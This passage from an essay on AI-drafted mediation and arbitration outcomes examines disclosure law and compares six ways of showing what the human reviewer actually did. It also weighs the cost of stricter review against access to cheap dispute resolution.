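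Under the Singapore Convention, a court can refuse to enforce a settlement if the mediator seriously breached the applicable standards and the party would not have settled otherwise. The second condition would be hard to prove. Park's participants were about as willing to accept a settlement plan whether or not AI was involved, so a court might reasonably doubt that knowing about the AI would have changed the party's mind. The convention covers only international commercial settlements, not consumer disputes such as the one over the jersey.

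Mediators' professional codes could support a duty to explain the use of AI. The 2005 US Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators call for parties to make free and informed choices about the process and the outcome. The European Code of Conduct for Mediators requires mediators to make sure the parties understand the mediator's role. Neither code mentions AI. Breaching a code might lead to a complaint against the mediator, but would not normally cancel the settlement.

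The EU AI Act also requires that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This rule covers a chatbot mediator but does not clearly cover a human mediator who sends AI-written messages under their own name, which is the arrangement most likely to mislead people about who wrote the messages.

The parties' right to refuse partly justifies these weaker controls, but only if they learn about the human's role before they sign.

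### Six ways to show what the human did

An institution could correct the three false beliefs about the human: that the human wrote the outcome, examined the case closely, and could and would have changed an unfair result. The table compares six options. None appears to have been tested on disputants, so the last column gives the closest evidence from observers.

| Option | False belief it addresses | How an institution or reviewer could game it | Main cost | Closest evidence |
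|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of who did what | All three, if specific | Using vague words such as "reviewed" | A few minutes per case | In Liu and Li's study, people held the human less responsible when they read that the human had done little |
| AI draft beside the final text | The human wrote it | Making cosmetic edits | Arguments about the differences | None |
| Record of changes | The human wrote it or examined the case closely | Making trivial edits or leaving a file open unread | Software and time to explain changes | None |
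| Published rates of change | The human would have changed an unfair result | Making unnecessary changes | Collecting and auditing the figures | None |
| Contact with the reviewer | The human examined the case closely | Providing someone with a script and no authority | Staff time for every conversation | Hearings raised fairness ratings in Chen and colleagues' 2022 experiments |
| Right to a fresh human process | The human would have changed an unfair result | Charging high fees or setting short deadlines | A second process for each request | One study found that being able to contest a decision contributed to perceived fairness |

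A useful statement would be much more specific than "human-reviewed". In the jersey dispute, it could read: "AI wrote this proposal. A mediator spent four minutes checking it, read your last ten messages but not the listing, and changed one term. The mediator had the power to reject it." The time should come from the software's records, although a file can be open without anyone reading it.

Showing the AI draft beside the final text gives parties more detail, but it could harm mediation. If the AI proposed a 60% refund and the mediator reduced it to 50%, the buyer would probably insist on 60%. One mediator whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed had already seen a negotiation stall after the parties anchored on an AI's figure. In arbitration, the losing party could cite every change the arbitrator made to argue that the AI was right. Publishing the draft might also conflict with the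 arbitrator's duty to keep deliberations secret.

A confidential record of changes would avoid some of these problems. The institution would store the AI's drafts, the reviewer's edits and the reasons for them, and release them only to someone investigating a complaint or a challenge to the outcome. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI, partly for their own protection. Such a record could have helped settle whether Jeanniot reached his conclusion before or after he used the tool. It would not correct a false belief that a party held when signing, so it works best alongside a statement.

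Publishing how often reviewers change drafts would take little effort and would expose any reviewer who never changes anything. But reviewers may change little because the drafts are good, or change a lot and make them worse. A better measure is how many known mistakes reviewers catch. An institution could insert mistakes into drafts from closed cases and mix those drafts into reviewers' normal work, making sure that none reached a real party.

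Suppose the institution inserts 50 mistakes. The thorough reviewer in the earlier invented example corrects 60% of wrong drafts and would catch about 30. The glancing reviewer corrects 5% and would catch two or three. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The institution could game the test by inserting obvious mistakes, so an outsider should choose them. The test should also include correct drafts, to show how often reviewers make them worse.

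Talking to the reviewer lets a party find out directly whether that person knows the case. For example, a seller who asks why the proposal doesn't account for the listing will learn whether the reviewer has read the listing. The conversation may also help parties feel heard, which none of the documents can do. But a friendly conversation with someone who has no power to change the proposal would strengthen the false belief it was meant to correct.

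A right to a fresh human process lets parties who are unhappy with the result have a person start again. They can use it without understanding what the reviewer did. The new person should form a view before seeing the AI's result, or the second process could become another brief review of the first. In arbitration, the parties would need to agree to this right beforehand, because an award is normally final. In mediation, they can already reject the proposal, so the right would mean a session with a human mediator before they give up or go to court.

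### The case against requiring too much

Cheap dispute resolution depends on using little human work. Suppose a documents-only arbitration normally takes ten hours of an arbitrator's time at $300 an hour, or $3,000. A saving of 35%, the minimum the AAA reports for its AI Arbitrator, would be $1,050. If the arbitrator then spent three and a half hours on extra review, records and explanations, that saving would be gone.

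The limit is much lower in small disputes. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, half an hour spent on a dispute over a $100 jersey costs $30. Few buyers would pay that, and a platform might stop offering mediation, leaving buyers with neither a careful human nor an AI mediator. Sullivan, Shack and Henry, in *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR*, expect efficiency gains from AI to give more people access to dispute resolution, but strict review requirements could reduce that benefit.

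Sullivan and colleagues also warn of a two-tier system, in which people with money get a human mediator and everyone else gets a standardised AI process. This is a good reason to require some access to a human, but not necessarily a thorough review of every case. If the law demands a human in every small dispute and nobody pays for the time, platforms have an incentive to hire people to approve proposals unread, which is the nominal involvement the requirement was meant to prevent.

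Offering a human on request could cost much less. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI mediation costs $20 per dispute and human mediation costs $200. If 10% of disputes go on to a human, the average cost is $20 + (0.10 × $200) = $40. The average reaches $200 only if 90% do. Requests would probably be more common in arbitration, where the losing party has little reason not to try again. A deposit, refunded if the party gets a better result, could discourage hopeless requests, but it would also deter people who cannot afford it.

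Disclosure also creates a legal risk, because a detailed account of the arbitrator's work gives the losing party more to attack. Experts interviewed for Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) link AI to an increase in challenges to awards. Courts can limit such challenges by requiring a significant breach, as in Quebec.

The strongest requirements therefore make most sense where the outcome is binding, the stakes are high and the parties cannot easily tell whether the result is fair. For a small dispute in which both sides can refuse, a platform could label the proposal "written by AI, not checked by a person" and offer a human mediator on request. On the invented figures above, the human mediators would add an average of $20 per dispute, while a one-minute review of every proposal would add $1. But the parties would not be misled about who had examined their case, and those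 who asked for a human would get a full mediation.
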